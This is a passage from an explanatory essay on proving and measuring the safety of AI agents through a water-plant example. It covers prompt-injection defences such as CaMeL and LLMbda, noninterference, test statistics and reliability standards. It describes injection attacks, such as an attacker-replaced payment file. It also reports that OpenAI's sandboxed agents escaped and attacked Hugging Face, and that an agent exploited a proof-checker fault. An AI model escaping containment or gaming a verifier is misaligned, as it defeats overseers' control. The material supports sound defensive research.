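Later experiments also found that CaMeL substantially reduced task completion. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, gave 112 multi-step professional tasks to groups of agents, using five different models. When each agent ran CaMeL, the share of completed tasks was on average 21.6 percentage points lower than in the same groups without it. For the two strongest models, the average drop was 13.4 points. The researchers configured no security policies, so these drops reflect the separation of planning from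 data and exclude any effect of label checks.

Garby and colleagues measured how CaMeL's policy checks affected task completion in their banking runs. With the policies on, CaMeL completed 18 of 48 runs with each of two models. With the policies off but the separation still in place, it completed 32 with one model and 34 with the other. In *SecureClaw* (2026), an adapted version of CaMeL's released code completed 29 of 97 ordinary tasks across all of AgentDojo, and none of 629 attacks succeeded.

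An agent can also have a low attack success rate because it does very little. *MetaPermit* (2026) reports 5,581 attacked runs in which the attack failed but CaMeL did not complete the user's task. In 4,706 of them, the agent made at most two tool calls. CaMeL needs the privileged model to produce one complete, well-formed program. The model in this experiment, MiniMax-M2.7, often stopped early, so another model might do much better.

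None of these figures weakens the structural argument, which covers the calls that the software refuses, regardless of how many tasks the agent completes. The completion rate is scope-dependent and varies with the policies, the model and the tasks. It also affects security, since operators may look for ways around an assistant that refuses half their work.

### Noninterference

A label check stops a particular call. Noninterference is a broader property: changing the data of one class cannot change what an observer sees in another. Let *s ≈ₙ t* mean that two starting states look the same to an observer who sees only data with labels up to *n*. A program that always finishes and makes no random choices has the property if, for every *n*:

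*s ≈ₙ t ⇒ result(s) ≈ₙ result(t).*

When *n* stands for public data, changing a secret cannot change any public result. When it stands for trusted data, changing an outsider's message cannot change anything the system still labels as trusted. If the valve accepted only trusted commands, an outsider could rewrite every message in the mailbox without affecting which commands reached the valve.

Agents complicate this definition because language models make random choices, and programs can get stuck or run forever. Garby and colleagues deal with both in LLMbda, a small programming language for agents. For two inputs that look the same to the observer, let *μ* and *ν* give the probabilities of each visible result. The property requires some *ω*, with a total of at most 1, such that for every result *r*:

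*μ(r) ≤ ω(r) and ν(r) ≤ ω(r).*

For example, suppose that with one message the agent reports "no fill" with probability 70% and "fill" with probability 20%, and never finishes in the other 10% of cases. With a different message, the figures are 65%, 25% and 10%. Adding the larger figure for each report gives 70% + 25% = 95%, which is below 100%, so the pair meets the condition. The unfinished runs could account for the difference. If the agent always finished, with 70% and 30% for one message and 65% and 35% for the other, the sum would be 105% and the condition would fail. When every run finishes, the two sets of probabilities must be identical to meet the condition. In general, they can differ by at most the average chance of not finishing, which is 10% in the first case.

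Garby and colleagues prove that every program in LLMbda has this property, including programs in which the model writes new code during the run. They checked the proof in Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can verify. The interpreter that calls the language model is also written in Lean, and they proved that it behaves as the theory describes.

CaMeL had no comparable theorem, and there were two known ways it could leak a secret, both through gaps in its label tracking. Its interpreter raised a variable's label only on the branch it took, so a skipped branch could reveal something about the secret that determined the choice. The loop that retried failed programs also ran outside the tracking, so an attacker could use repeated attempts to learn a secret one bit at a time.

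FIDES proves explicit secrecy, a weaker property than full noninterference. Explicit secrecy covers secret data that the program copies into a public place, but not what an observer can infer from timing or from the order in which the agent calls its tools. Costa and colleagues consider full noninterference too restrictive for a useful agent, because it would rule out nearly every public action after the agent had read a secret.

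LLMbda has an exception for such cases. A program can "endorse" untrusted data, which means relabelling it as trusted. The plant's engineers might endorse a tank number that came from a message, after checking that it is one of the plant's real tanks. A second theorem, called insulated noninterference, covers programs that do this. It holds for any untrusted inputs the attacker chooses and any data the program endorses, but it protects only secrecy. An attacker cannot use endorsement to extract the plant's confidential records, but could still influence the fill volume if the program endorsed that volume without checking it.

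The same weakness appeared in the banking tests. An agent written in LLMbda resisted the attack in all but two of 1,296 attacked runs. In both failures, the user had asked the agent to pay according to a text file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a false payment request. Without endorsement, the label checks block this attack, but they also block the same task when the file is genuine. To tell the two apart, somebody has to judge whether the file's contents are plausible.

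If a plan contains no endorsement, even a completely compromised model can do only what the tools' own checks permit. The valve controller offers the same kind of protection. Whoever writes the tools must still label sources correctly and put a check on every sensitive action.

### Why tests cannot establish that no exploit exists

An exploit is an input or program that makes a system do something it must never do. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁*, compare the logical forms of two statements. Let *Viol(P, x, s)* mean that program *P*, running on input *x*, has broken its safety rule within *s* steps. Then:

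*P is safe: for every x and every s, Viol(P, x, s) is false.*

*P is unsafe: for some x and some s, Viol(P, x, s) is true.*

The paper's title uses logicians' symbols for these forms, Π₁ for statements about every case and Σ₁ for statements that some case exists. One exploit proves the second statement, and anyone can confirm the exploit by running it. A clean test shows only that the input tested did no harm, so after 3,000 clean runs an attacker can still send the plant an input that its engineers haven't tried.

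Suppose approval codes have eight digits and a programming mistake makes the controller accept one code the console never issued. A tester who tries 3,000 random codes has about a 0.003% chance of finding it. An engineer who reads the few lines that compare codes may notice the mistake at once, and so may an attacker who gets hold of the program.

An AI system that hunts for exploits proposes candidates, and software runs each one to see whether it works. Kang and Kim prove that for any such procedure with a stopping rule, there are infinitely many unsafe programs for which it would report no exploits. Their result extends Alan Turing's proof that no general method can decide whether an arbitrary program will ever halt. A stronger model finds more exploits within the same budget, but a search that finds none still does not show that none exist.

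Real computers have finite memory, so somebody could in principle check every state, but this is practical only for very small devices. A controller with 20 bits of memory has about a million states, and checking them all would be a proof. One with 300 bits has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ states, and ordinary computers have billions of bits. This is a practical reason to keep an enforcement point small.

Turing's result also doesn't rule out a proof for one particular program. The usual method is to find an invariant, a condition that holds at the start, remains true after every possible step and excludes the bad outcome. For claim 1, the invariant could be that the valve is shut unless the controller has received a valid code for the current opening. The engineers check that the valve starts shut and that no instruction in the controller's program can open it without such a code. They don't have to list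 the messages or the model's requests, because the argument covers every sequence of steps.

Kang and Kim count a statement as assured only when someone has derived it, and they allow no degrees of assurance. This definition suits claims that something never happens, but it leaves out the evidence that tests provide for claims about how often something happens. For a fault that occurs at random, test evidence may be all an engineer needs.

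### Where a proof moves the risk

A proof does not remove every risk. Kang and Kim list four places to which it moves the risk, and each has a counterpart at the water plant:

- The verifier: the program that checks the proof must accept only valid proofs. In 2026 Lean's developers fixed several faults of this kind, one of which an OpenAI agent had used to derive a false statement. Anyone who relies on a proof in Lean, including those about LLMbda, depends on the checker in this way.
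- The theory: the axioms behind the proof must not contradict each other. Mathematicians have studied the common ones for a century, so this is the least of the plant's worries.
- The definitions: the formal rule must express what people mean by safety. A proof of claim 1 does not cover contaminated backflow.
- The schema: this is the link between the symbols in the proof and the real equipment. It determines which channels count as inputs and which events count as violations. If it omits the maintenance laptop, the proof is valid and the valve can still move.

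According to Kang and Kim, different proofs can share the first three, while the schema needs checking on every deployed system. Growth is therefore most likely to cause problems in the schema, since each new source, program or actuator can make it incomplete. The definitions may need revision too. For example, if the plant adds a pump that doses chlorine, the old rule about the valve is still correct but no longer covers everything that could go wrong.

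An incident in July 2026 shows how an incomplete description can matter. OpenAI was running agents in an isolated environment to measure how well they could find and use security flaws. The agents got out, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Kang and Kim, who draw on OpenAI's report, the company had tested and validated the isolation boundary beforehand. The agents combined several previously unknown flaws, and one permitted component could do more than OpenAI had assumed in its tests.

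Nobody had proved this boundary secure, but Kang and Kim argue that a proof based on the same assumptions about the environment would have been valid and the agents would still have escaped. An isolated environment works only if every way out passes through its monitor. The plant's engineers similarly assume that no other route leads to the valve. They can check this fully if they can list every connection, but the result holds only while the list matches the plant.

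### From seL4 to a full-size helicopter

The best-known verified enforcement point is seL4, a microkernel. A microkernel is the small core of an operating system that keeps programs apart and controls what each can reach. In 2009, seL4's developers published a proof that its code meets its specification. At the plant, seL4 could keep the program that checks approval codes separate from the one that runs the assistant. If an attacker took over the assistant, the kernel would stop the assistant from altering the checker's memory or using a device without permission.

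The proof assumes that the hardware behaves as its description states, so a faulty memory chip could defeat the separation. The boot code must also start the kernel in the right state, because an invariant that is false at the start gives no protection later. The proof covers only certain configurations, meaning combinations of processor type and kernel settings, so a kernel on a different processor might run well without being covered by the proof. The developers have extended the list of covered configurations over the years, so the plant's engineers would have to compare their exact build with the current list.

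The kernel also enforces whatever permissions the engineers give it. If they allow the assistant to write directly to the valve, seL4 will let it. seL4's guarantee supports claim 1 only if the list of permissions and the program that checks codes are both correct.

The High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS), which the US defence research agency DARPA began in 2012, carried verified components from a small vehicle to a much larger one. It first rebuilt the software of a quadcopter, then moved to Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-size helicopter that can fly without a pilot. The engineers reused the seL4 kernel, along with tools for describing a system's architecture and generating code from the description. They had to work out again how to divide the software into isolated parts, which connections to allow and how to fit the new components to the helicopter's equipment.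 They kept some of the existing software and ran it inside a virtual machine, where the kernel could confine it.

A red team, a group of specialists who play the attacker, started with access to one of the isolated parts of the helicopter's software and could not reach the flight controls from there. By Kang and Kim's argument, this does not prove that no route existed, because the team could try only a limited number of attacks. The kernel's proof already covered every input to it, so the red team's work was valuable mainly for testing what the proof did not cover: the permissions, the connections, and how well the model matched the actual helicopter.

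## What failure-free running proves about a larger system

A clean test cannot show that a failure is impossible, but it can put a limit on how often failures happen. Suppose every run of the water-plant assistant has the same unknown probability *p* of ending in an unsafe action, and no run affects another. The probability that *n* runs all end safely is:

*(1 − p)ⁿ.*

The engineers want the largest *p* that is still reasonably consistent with a clean record, so they set this expression equal to 5% and solve for *p*:

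*p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.*

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded from 2.996. Dividing it by 3,000 runs gives 0.1%. If the true rate were higher, the engineers would have had less than a 5% chance of finishing the trial without an unsafe action. Statisticians therefore call 0.1% an upper bound at 95% confidence. At 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6 and the bound rises to 0.15%.

The true rate may be much lower than 0.1%, or even zero, but the record alone cannot establish that. At 200 actions a day, a rate of 0.1% would produce one unsafe action every five days on average. To bring the bound down to one unsafe action a year, the engineers would need about 219,000 clean runs.

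The same record can also support a forecast. According to Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, an assessor who starts with no opinion about a system's failure rate and then watches it run for some time without failing should give it only about an even chance of running that long again without failing. If every value of *p* was equally likely before a trial of 3,000 actions, and all of them were safe, the chance that the next 3,000 are all safe is 3,001/6,001, or about 50%.

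### Conditions behind the formula

Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, report that many developers would like to "put in the numbers" from their operating records and read off a reliability level. They say this generally won't work, because the records do not meet the conditions of the mathematics. Their conditions include:

- a constant probability of failure;
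- runs that do not depend on earlier runs;
- the same distribution of inputs in the future as in the record;
- detection of every failure, with no false alarms.

The plant's trial could easily break the second condition, because the runs are not independent if the assistant remembers earlier messages or if each run starts with the water level that the last one left. The engineers can fix this by resetting the assistant and the simulated tank before every run, but the deployment would then have to reset the assistant too. Ladkin and Littlewood discuss an operating system with about 100 million failure-free hours. They treat everything between start-up and shut-down as a single run, whose input is the whole sequence of inputs in that period. Such a sequence will hardly ever occur twice, so the total number of hours is much weaker evidence than it seems. An assistant that runs for weeks with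 a growing memory has the same problem.

Imperfect detection raises the bound. If the trial's checks would detect an unsafe action only half the time, 3,000 clean runs provide about as much evidence as 1,500 with perfect detection, and the bound doubles to 0.2%.

### What very low rates demand

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, worked out how long engineers would have to test systems that must almost never fail. One of their examples is a system with a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour mission, which fails on average once in 10¹⁰ hours, or about 1.14 million years. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, engineers would expect to wait 114 years for the first failure, and they can rarely afford more than ten copies of a fault-tolerant system.

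Correcting faults during the test does not shorten it enough to make it practical. Butler and Finelli took data from an experiment in which programmers removed faults one at a time and the failure probability fell after each correction. They extended the trend for one program and found that reaching the required failure probability would mean removing 23 faults. Finding the last of these would take about 340,000 years of testing.

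Kalra and Paddock applied the same arithmetic to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). In the United States, about 1.09 people died per 100 million miles of human driving. Showing with 95% confidence that self-driving cars do no worse would take 275 million miles without a death, which is 3 divided by the human rate. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. A company can measure more frequent events, such as crashes with injuries, over far fewer miles, but the result doesn't directly support a claim about deaths.

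Nobody has overturned these calculations, but useful measurements are still possible at less extreme rates. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. Ladkin and Littlewood also mention Bishop (2013), who derived an upper limit on expected accidents by accounting for other safeguards that may prevent an accident and for developers' correction of faults once they appear.

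Butler and Finelli noted an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely but that engineers can test quickly. With one input a month and a tenth of a second per test, testing even to their extreme target takes only 16 days. They considered this combination unusual, since slow systems usually take longer to process each input. The water plant falls in between. Suppose the target is at most one unsafe action in ten years, or one in 730,000 actions. Showing this takes about 2.2 million clean runs, or 30 years of operation at the real plant. A simulator that completes a run in ten seconds would need about 250 days, and several simulators could share the work. The result would then depend on how well the simulators represent the plant.

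### When the mix of situations changes

An operational profile describes which situations a system meets in use and how often each occurs. The 3/n bound applies to the profile used in the test. If the deployment has a different profile, the engineers have to adjust the bound.

Let *qᵢ* be the share of situation *i* in the test, *rᵢ* its share in the deployment and *pᵢ* the failure rate in that situation. If *pᵢ* itself stays the same, the overall rates are:

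*test: P = Σ qᵢpᵢ*

*deployment: P′ = Σ rᵢpᵢ = Σ (rᵢ/qᵢ) qᵢpᵢ ≤ (largest rᵢ/qᵢ) × P.*

The engineers must therefore divide each situation's share in the deployment by its share in the trial, then multiply the bound by the largest of these ratios. For example, if 1% of the trial's messages concerned a tank under maintenance, but contractors' mailboxes raise this share to 20% in the deployment, they must multiply the bound by at least 20.

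| Situation | Share in the test | Share in the deployment | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary request | 99% | 80% | 0.8 |
| Tank under maintenance | 1% | 20% | 20 |

The bound rises from 0.1% to 2%, or four unsafe actions a day, because only about 30 of the 3,000 runs involved a tank under maintenance. Thirty clean runs cannot exclude a failure rate of 10% in that situation. If a fifth of all cases involve such a tank and fail at that rate, 2% of all cases fail.

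The engineers don't have to repeat the whole trial. With *nᵢ* clean runs in situation *i*, the bound for the new mix is 3 times the largest value of *rᵢ/nᵢ*. Another 570 clean runs with tanks under maintenance would bring the total for that situation to 600 and the bound back to 3 × 20%/600 = 0.1%. The 2,970 ordinary runs are already enough.

A situation that never occurred in the test has no bound at all. If the trial contained no messages sent during a power cut, the assistant could fail every time one arrives, and the record would look the same. Should such messages make up 1% of the deployment, they could account for two unsafe actions a day. (A fixed profile also cannot describe an attacker, who chooses the situation and can try again.)

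Engineers may not know which situations matter. Ladkin and Littlewood describe software that stops performing its critical function when a particular combination of inputs switches it into a maintenance mode. The operating record usually leaves out maintenance, so a new application could match the record in every respect except for an occasional input that triggers this mode, and the software would then keep failing. They therefore want the two distributions to be identical, not just similar. In another of their cases, a developer assured assessors that a program did not depend on GPS signals, but the program soon stopped working properly after the assessors switched on a GPS jammer.

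### "Proven in use" in the standards

Safety standards let a manufacturer use a record of past operation to qualify a component that it did not develop under those standards. IEC 61508 calls such a component "proven in use". According to Analog Devices' *The Math Behind Proven in Use*, this is the standard's route 2S, while route 1S requires the developer to follow all the applicable requirements. ISO 26262, the standard for road vehicles, has its own version of proven in use.

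A manufacturer must show enough operating hours, comparable conditions in the old and new applications, no uncontrolled design changes, and complete records of failures. Analog Devices gives the formula for the hours:

*required hours = target mean time to failure × χ²/2,*

where χ² comes from a statistical table and depends on the confidence level and the number of failures. With no failures, χ²/2 is 3.0 at 95% confidence, so the formula is the 3/n rule expressed in hours. The two standards ask for different levels of confidence.

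| | IEC 61508 | ISO 26262 |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 95% or 99% | 70% |
| Failure-free hours to show at most one failure in 10 million hours | 30 million or 46 million | 12 million |

At 70% confidence, the plant's same 3,000 runs would give a bound of 0.04% instead of 0.1%, but a system that fails at exactly that rate would have a 30% chance of completing them without a failure. A claim can still be supported after one failure, but at 95% confidence the requirement rises from 30 million hours to about 47 million. Some engineers reject this and insist on correcting the fault and starting again from zero.

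Analog Devices lists several ways a record can mislead. The manufacturer may count units as running while they sit in storage, users may not report minor failures, and redundant equipment can hide a fault. IEC 61508 also requires an analysis of any differences between the old and new operating environments. ISO (2012) provides a worked example for vehicles, with separate steps for defining the component, analysing changes and setting target values.

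Design changes matter because new code brings new faults. Bishop, Bloomfield and Froome, in *Justifying the use of software of uncertain pedigree*, give a worst-case formula for software whose developers correct faults as users report them. If a program starts with *N* faults and fails *d* times before each correction, then after a usage time *t*:

*mean time to failure ≥ e × t/(N × d), with e ≈ 2.718.*

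If a program starts with 10 faults and each is corrected as soon as it is found, 1,000 days of use guarantee a mean time to failure of at least about 272 days. If an upgrade then adds five faults, the guaranteed minimum after ten days of using the new version is at most about 5.4 days. A product that keeps gaining functions may therefore never become more reliable, however long it has been in use. Bishop and colleagues conclude that years of use count most for small, stable programs with good fault reporting.

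The standards give this kind of evidence limited weight. The 61508 Association's *CASS TOEs for Software Assessment in Relation to IEC 61508-3:2010* (2015) reproduces an informal three-level scale of rigour from IEC 61508, with field trials at the lowest level and formal proof at the highest.

### What nuclear regulators accept

The Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software distinguishes statistical tests designed for the purpose from operating experience. It estimates that about 50,000 randomly selected test cases without a failure would support a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ per demand at 99% confidence (the formula gives 46,000). The cases must reflect real operating conditions, including how temperature and pressure vary when something goes wrong. The task force recommends such tests where practicable, but its members treat any claim of a failure probability below 10⁻⁴ for a single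 software-based system with "extreme caution".

In the task force's view, operating experience can earn the same kind of credit as a factory or site test, but only if:

- the functions and the inputs, including their ranges and rates, are demonstrably the same as in the earlier installations;
- the records identify the software version, configuration and operating conditions;
- the operator shows that the data omit no fault that matters for safety;
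- the analysis takes maintenance and software changes into account.

Failure-free running provides no evidence about a function that the earlier application never used. This is a particular problem for protective functions, which may act only rarely. Suppose that in only 30 of the 3,000 runs at the water plant, the assistant requested more water than the tank could hold. Only those 30 runs tested the overflow limit, so the bound on its failure rate is about 10%.

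From 2008 to 2010, Andy Loebl reviewed a claim by a US company and its partner that their software was suitable for new nuclear power reactors because it had run for four or five decades without a failure. Loebl (2013), in *Proposed rewrite of IEC 61508 "proven in use" assessment conditions for SW*, shared his notes during a discussion of a German proposal to tighten the standard. The proposal aimed to ensure that the relevant statistics of the future use match those of the recorded use.

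### Ladkin's temperature sensor

One reason for the proposal was that IEC 61508 required only "sufficiently similar" use. In *Assessing Critical SW as “Proven in Use”*, Ladkin (2013) invented an example to show how an assessor could follow that wording and still approve a dangerous component.

A manufacturer's 100 temperature sensors in the field have together run for over half a million hours without a dangerous failure. SIL 1 allows at most one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours, and 300,000 hours without one are enough to show this with 95% confidence. The manufacturer has to change some supporting chips, but strong evidence shows the new ones carry out the same instructions. The new plant regularly gets as hot as the old plants did in an emergency, though never hotter than the sensor's specification allows.

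The new chips raise more error signals in the heat. The software can handle these signals, but it has never handled four at once, and the log fills up the third time that happens. In the old plants, a hot episode led to a shutdown, which cleared the log, but in the new plant the sensor fails about every two weeks.

The half-million hours were real, and each new condition was within the specification, but the frequency of extreme conditions and the time between restarts had changed. Fixing the fault also creates a new software version, whose record starts at zero unless the manufacturer can show that the unchanged part is separate. If the next customer needs SIL 2, the manufacturer must have at least 3 million failure-free hours in the new conditions.

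### Do hours of use say anything about software?

Some engineers reject the whole approach because software, unlike hardware, does not fail at random. In a message reproduced in Ricque's *Qualifying SW as "proven in use"* (2013), Matthew Squair imagines a program with a fatal fault that its current environment never triggers. The program could run there for an hour or a thousand years without failing. He concludes that the number of hours has no bearing on whether software is safe.

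Butler and Finelli doubted that anyone could measure very low failure rates, but they had already answered part of this argument. Even if a program never changes, it fails unpredictably because its inputs arrive unpredictably. For a given usage profile, the length of the operating record determines which faults it would probably have revealed.

| Share of inputs that trigger the fault | Chance that 3,000 runs miss it |
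|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | less than one in a trillion |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 74% |
| none in the test's profile | 100% |

Squair's program belongs in the last row, where extra hours are worthless. Extra hours do count in the other three rows, so his conclusion is too broad. He also asks whether 100 hours in each of three environments are worth as much as 300 hours in one. According to the table, the three environments may reveal faults that the single one never triggers, but 300 hours in one environment give a tighter bound for that environment.

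The dispute continued in a 2015 exchange, in which Nick Tudor described software that passes its trial and then reaches a user who triggers its one fault every time. Thomas (2015), in *Software reliability (or whatever you would prefer to call it)*, replied that statistics need a sufficiently large and representative sample. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, renewed the objection and pointed out that IEC 61508 accepts these statistical techniques while DO-178C rejects them. Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, answered that their examples break the conditions the mathematics requires. He nevertheless called their warning against misusing statistics "apt" in *Safety-Critical Systems eJournal* (2022), and conceded that engineers often find it hard to ensure that the conditions hold.

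That concession matters more for a deployment than the dispute over principle, because even someone who fully accepts the statistics needs records good enough to use them. Ricque knew of no manufacturer in the industries behind the standard that had a solid process for collecting data from users. Protection systems also face few demands unless the plant has constant problems. An AI system that logs every message and action has an advantage here, provided someone can recognise an unsafe action in the log.

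### Ariane flight 501

On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds into its flight sequence. Its inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's position and movement, used software that had flown successfully on Ariane 4.

One part of it aligned the system before launch. This part had a reason to run for some seconds after lift-off on Ariane 4, but it served no purpose in flight on Ariane 5. It converted a number related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. The original engineers left this conversion unprotected because the value could not become that large on Ariane 4.

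Ariane 5 followed a different path and gained horizontal velocity much faster. The number became too large, and the reference system shut down. The backup unit had failed the same way a moment earlier because it ran the same software. The main computer then treated diagnostic data from the failed unit as flight data and turned the engine nozzles sharply. The rocket veered off course and broke apart.

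According to the notes that Loebl shared, the software performed exactly as specified. The inquiry board reported in 1996 that the specification did not include Ariane 5's trajectory. Ariane 4's operational profile did not include the velocities that caused the failure, so another hundred Ariane 4 flights would not have improved the evidence for Ariane 5. A ground test with the new trajectory could have revealed the fault.

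### Combining a record with other evidence

The 3/n bound does not use anything engineers know about a design. Bayesian inference can include this knowledge. An assessor assigns a probability to each possible failure rate before the test, then updates these probabilities with the results. But few people can justify a complete set of probabilities for software, and a set chosen for convenience can make the result look better than it should.

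In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports. The calculation then uses the set of probabilities that gives the least favourable result while still agreeing with those beliefs. Ladkin and Littlewood cite Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), who make conservative predictions by combining operating history with evidence that software is free of faults.

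Suppose the plant's engineers analyse the valve controller and conclude that, with probability *θ*, it can never accept a command without a valid approval code. They then send it *n* commands without a valid code, chosen in the same way as those it will receive in operation, and it refuses them all. They want to know how confident they can be that it accepts at most a fraction *b* of such commands.

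In the worst case, all the remaining probability, 1 − *θ*, belongs to a failure rate just above *b*. That rate is too high for the requirement, but low enough to have the best chance of surviving the test. Bayes' rule then gives:

*confidence ≥ θ/(θ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ).*

For 3,000 refused commands and a limit of 0.01%, the results are:

| Belief before the test that the controller has no such fault | Minimum confidence after the test |
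|---|---|
| 0% | 0% |
| 50% | 57% |
| 90% | 92% |
| 99% | 99.3% |

The test adds little, because 3,000 commands would probably miss a fault that appears once in 10,000. To raise their confidence from 90% to 95%, the engineers need about 7,500 clean tests, whereas the 3/n rule would require 30,000. Their confidence is a degree of belief, while the confidence in the 3/n rule describes how rarely a worse system would pass. The reduction in tests depends entirely on the initial 90%, so the engineers have to justify that figure with the analysis of the controller, not with the same test results.

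An old system's record can contribute to such a belief about its replacement. Suppose an assessor is 95% sure that the old controller meets the limit and 90% sure that the new one is at least as good. The chance that either belief is wrong is at most 15%, so the assessor can be at least 85% sure that the new controller meets the limit. After five successive replacements, with 10% doubt about each, that guaranteed minimum would fall to 45%.

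Littlewood, Salako, Strigini and Zhao examined this kind of argument in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced by a Thought-to-be-Better One* (2020). They found that even when an assessor is certain the new software is better, starting from the old system's probabilities can give an optimistic result for the new one after further tests.

Rarer faults are harder to find. Suppose the old controller has a 90% chance of being free of faults and a 10% chance of wrongly accepting 1% of commands. If the engineers assume the same figures for the new controller and it passes 3,000 tests, they will have practically no doubt left, since a 1% fault would almost certainly have appeared. But the improvement may only have reduced the possible fault from 1% of commands to 0.05%. A fault that rare has a 22% chance of going undetected in 3,000 tests, so the engineers should still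 believe there is a 2.4% chance that it exists.

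## What happens when sources are added

The water plant tested its assistant with one mailbox and wants to connect up to 20 sources. Its engineers could repeat the trial with two mailboxes and then three, but 20 sources can be combined in more than a million ways. They need to know when a result for a few sources holds for any number.

Sources don't appear in the proof of claim 1, so the claim holds for any number of them as long as its four conditions hold. Claims are harder to extend to more sources when the sources affect each other. Suppose several programs feed requests to the assistant, and no two of them may ask to fill the same tank at once. This rule might always hold with two programs but sometimes fail with five.

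### From a few sources to any number

Parameterised verification tries to prove a property for every size of a system at once. Here the parameter is the number of sources, *n*, and the claim has the form:

*for every n, the system with n sources satisfies P.*

Each of these systems may be finite, so that a computer can check it completely. But Apt and Kozen (1986), in *Limits for automatic verification of finite-state concurrent systems*, proved that no general method can decide the claim for all *n*. For any program, one can build a system for each *n* that runs the program for *n* steps and raises an alarm if it halts. Anyone can check one such system, but showing that no size ever raises the alarm means showing that the program never halts, and Turing proved that no general method can decide that for every program.

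Passing tests at every size up to 1,000 sources doesn't show that the system will pass with 1,001, unless the engineers know something more about the system. Suppose the plant's software stores the number of each source in four bits, which can distinguish only 16 sources. Tests with 1 to 16 sources would all pass, but a 17th source would get the same number as the first. If the first is the control room's own mailbox, the software would label everything from the 17th as trusted.

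For some families of systems, checking whether a property holds at one small size, called a cutoff, is enough to determine whether it holds at all larger sizes. *Reasoning about Rings* (Emerson and Namjoshi, 1995) gives cutoffs for rings of identical programs that pass a token from one to the next, where a program may take certain steps only while holding the token.

| What the property concerns | Ring size that settles all larger rings |
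|---|---|
| each program by itself | 2 |
| each program and its neighbour | 3 |
| any two programs | 4 |

The rule about filling a tank concerns any two programs, so if the plant's programs formed such a ring, the engineers could prove the rule for 20 or 2,000 programs by checking it with four. The theorem applies only if the programs are finite and communicate only through the token, the token carries no data, and the property does not depend on counting individual steps. Suzuki showed in 1988 that the general question is undecidable for rings whose messages carry data. The theorem therefore does not cover mailboxes and logs that send each other text.

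Wolper (1986), in *Expressing Interesting Properties of Programs in Propositional Temporal Logic*, addressed the number of possible messages rather than the number of programs. A program is data-independent if it moves and copies data but its behavior doesn't depend on the contents. To show that a data-independent queue never loses, repeats or reorders messages, engineers can check streams in which one message is red, one is blue and the rest are identical white messages, with the red and blue messages in every possible position, instead of trying every text. If the red and blue messages always come out once each and in the right order, so will any two real messages.

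The plant could use this result for the queue that carries mail to the assistant and for the software that attaches labels, but not for the language model, because the model's behaviour depends on the words it reads.

Engineers often rely on a weaker idea, the small-scope hypothesis, associated with Daniel Jackson and his design-checking tool Alloy. It holds that most design faults show up in some small example, so checking all small cases will find most of them. Unlike a cutoff, which is a theorem about a class of systems, this is a rule of thumb based on the faults people have found. The four-bit numbering fault is an exception, and attackers look for exceptions. An exhaustive check of three sources in every order is still a good way to find mistakes in how sources interact. If it finds none, the property has been demonstrated for three sources but remains unproven for 20.

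### Why secure parts can form an insecure whole

Proving a property for each source separately may not prove it for all of them together. That depends on whether the property concerns single executions (complete histories of a system's inputs and outputs) or compares executions with each other.

Claim 1 concerns single executions, since anyone with a full log can see whether the valve opened without a code. Let *S* be the set of executions a system can produce and *T* the set of acceptable ones. The claim is then:

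*S ⊆ T.*

If the engineers remove some behaviours from *S*, those that remain are still in *T*, so the claim survives.

Noninterference compares a system's executions. The version relevant here requires that every public output possible with one secret input also be possible with any other. McLean (1994), in *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets*, shows that such a property can fail when executions are removed. His example starts with a system in which every combination of inputs and outputs can occur, so the public outputs reveal nothing about the secret inputs. He then removes every execution except those in which the public output repeats the previous secret input. The resulting system reveals every secret input, even though all its executions were possible in the original system.

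Clarkson and Schneider (2010) called properties of sets of executions hyperproperties. Such a property, *H*, is a collection of acceptable sets, and the claim becomes:

*S ∈ H.*

Suppose the water plant's public page lists the tanks in random order, and a new version always puts any tank with a confidential fault first. Readers can now learn about the faults, but testers looking at one list at a time would see nothing wrong, because the old page could have shown any of the same lists. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *PACE* that noninterference for an AI agent compares probability distributions over its runs, so a finite sample cannot conclusively show a violation. By contrast, one bad run would be enough to show a violation of claim 1.

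#### McCullough's two components

In the 1980s Daryl McCullough found two components that each satisfy a noninterference condition but together violate it. UC Davis' *Lecture 12, April 24* (2026) names the components "cat" and "dog". In a simplified version, component A receives secret messages from outside, and component B exchanges secret messages only with A. Each can send the other any number of messages. At a stop signal, each publishes whether the total number of secret messages it has sent and received is odd or even.

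Neither component reveals anything on its own. If A publishes "odd", an observer can't tell whether outsiders sent A two messages or three, because A may itself have sent any number of messages to B. The same is true of B.

Now suppose A and B are connected. Let *h* be the number of secret messages from outside and *m* the number that pass between A and B. If messages arrive immediately and both components stop counting at the same moment, A counts *h + m* and B counts *m*, so their counts differ by *h*.

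| From outside (*h*) | Between A and B (*m*) | A publishes | B publishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | even | even |
| 1 | 4 | odd | even |
| 1 | 3 | even | odd |
| 2 | 3 | odd | odd |

If the two answers differ, an odd number of secret messages came from outside, so at least one did. Two would produce equal answers, although the lecture takes equal answers to mean that none came. The random messages that concealed *h* in A's count also appear in B's count, so comparing the counts cancels them out.

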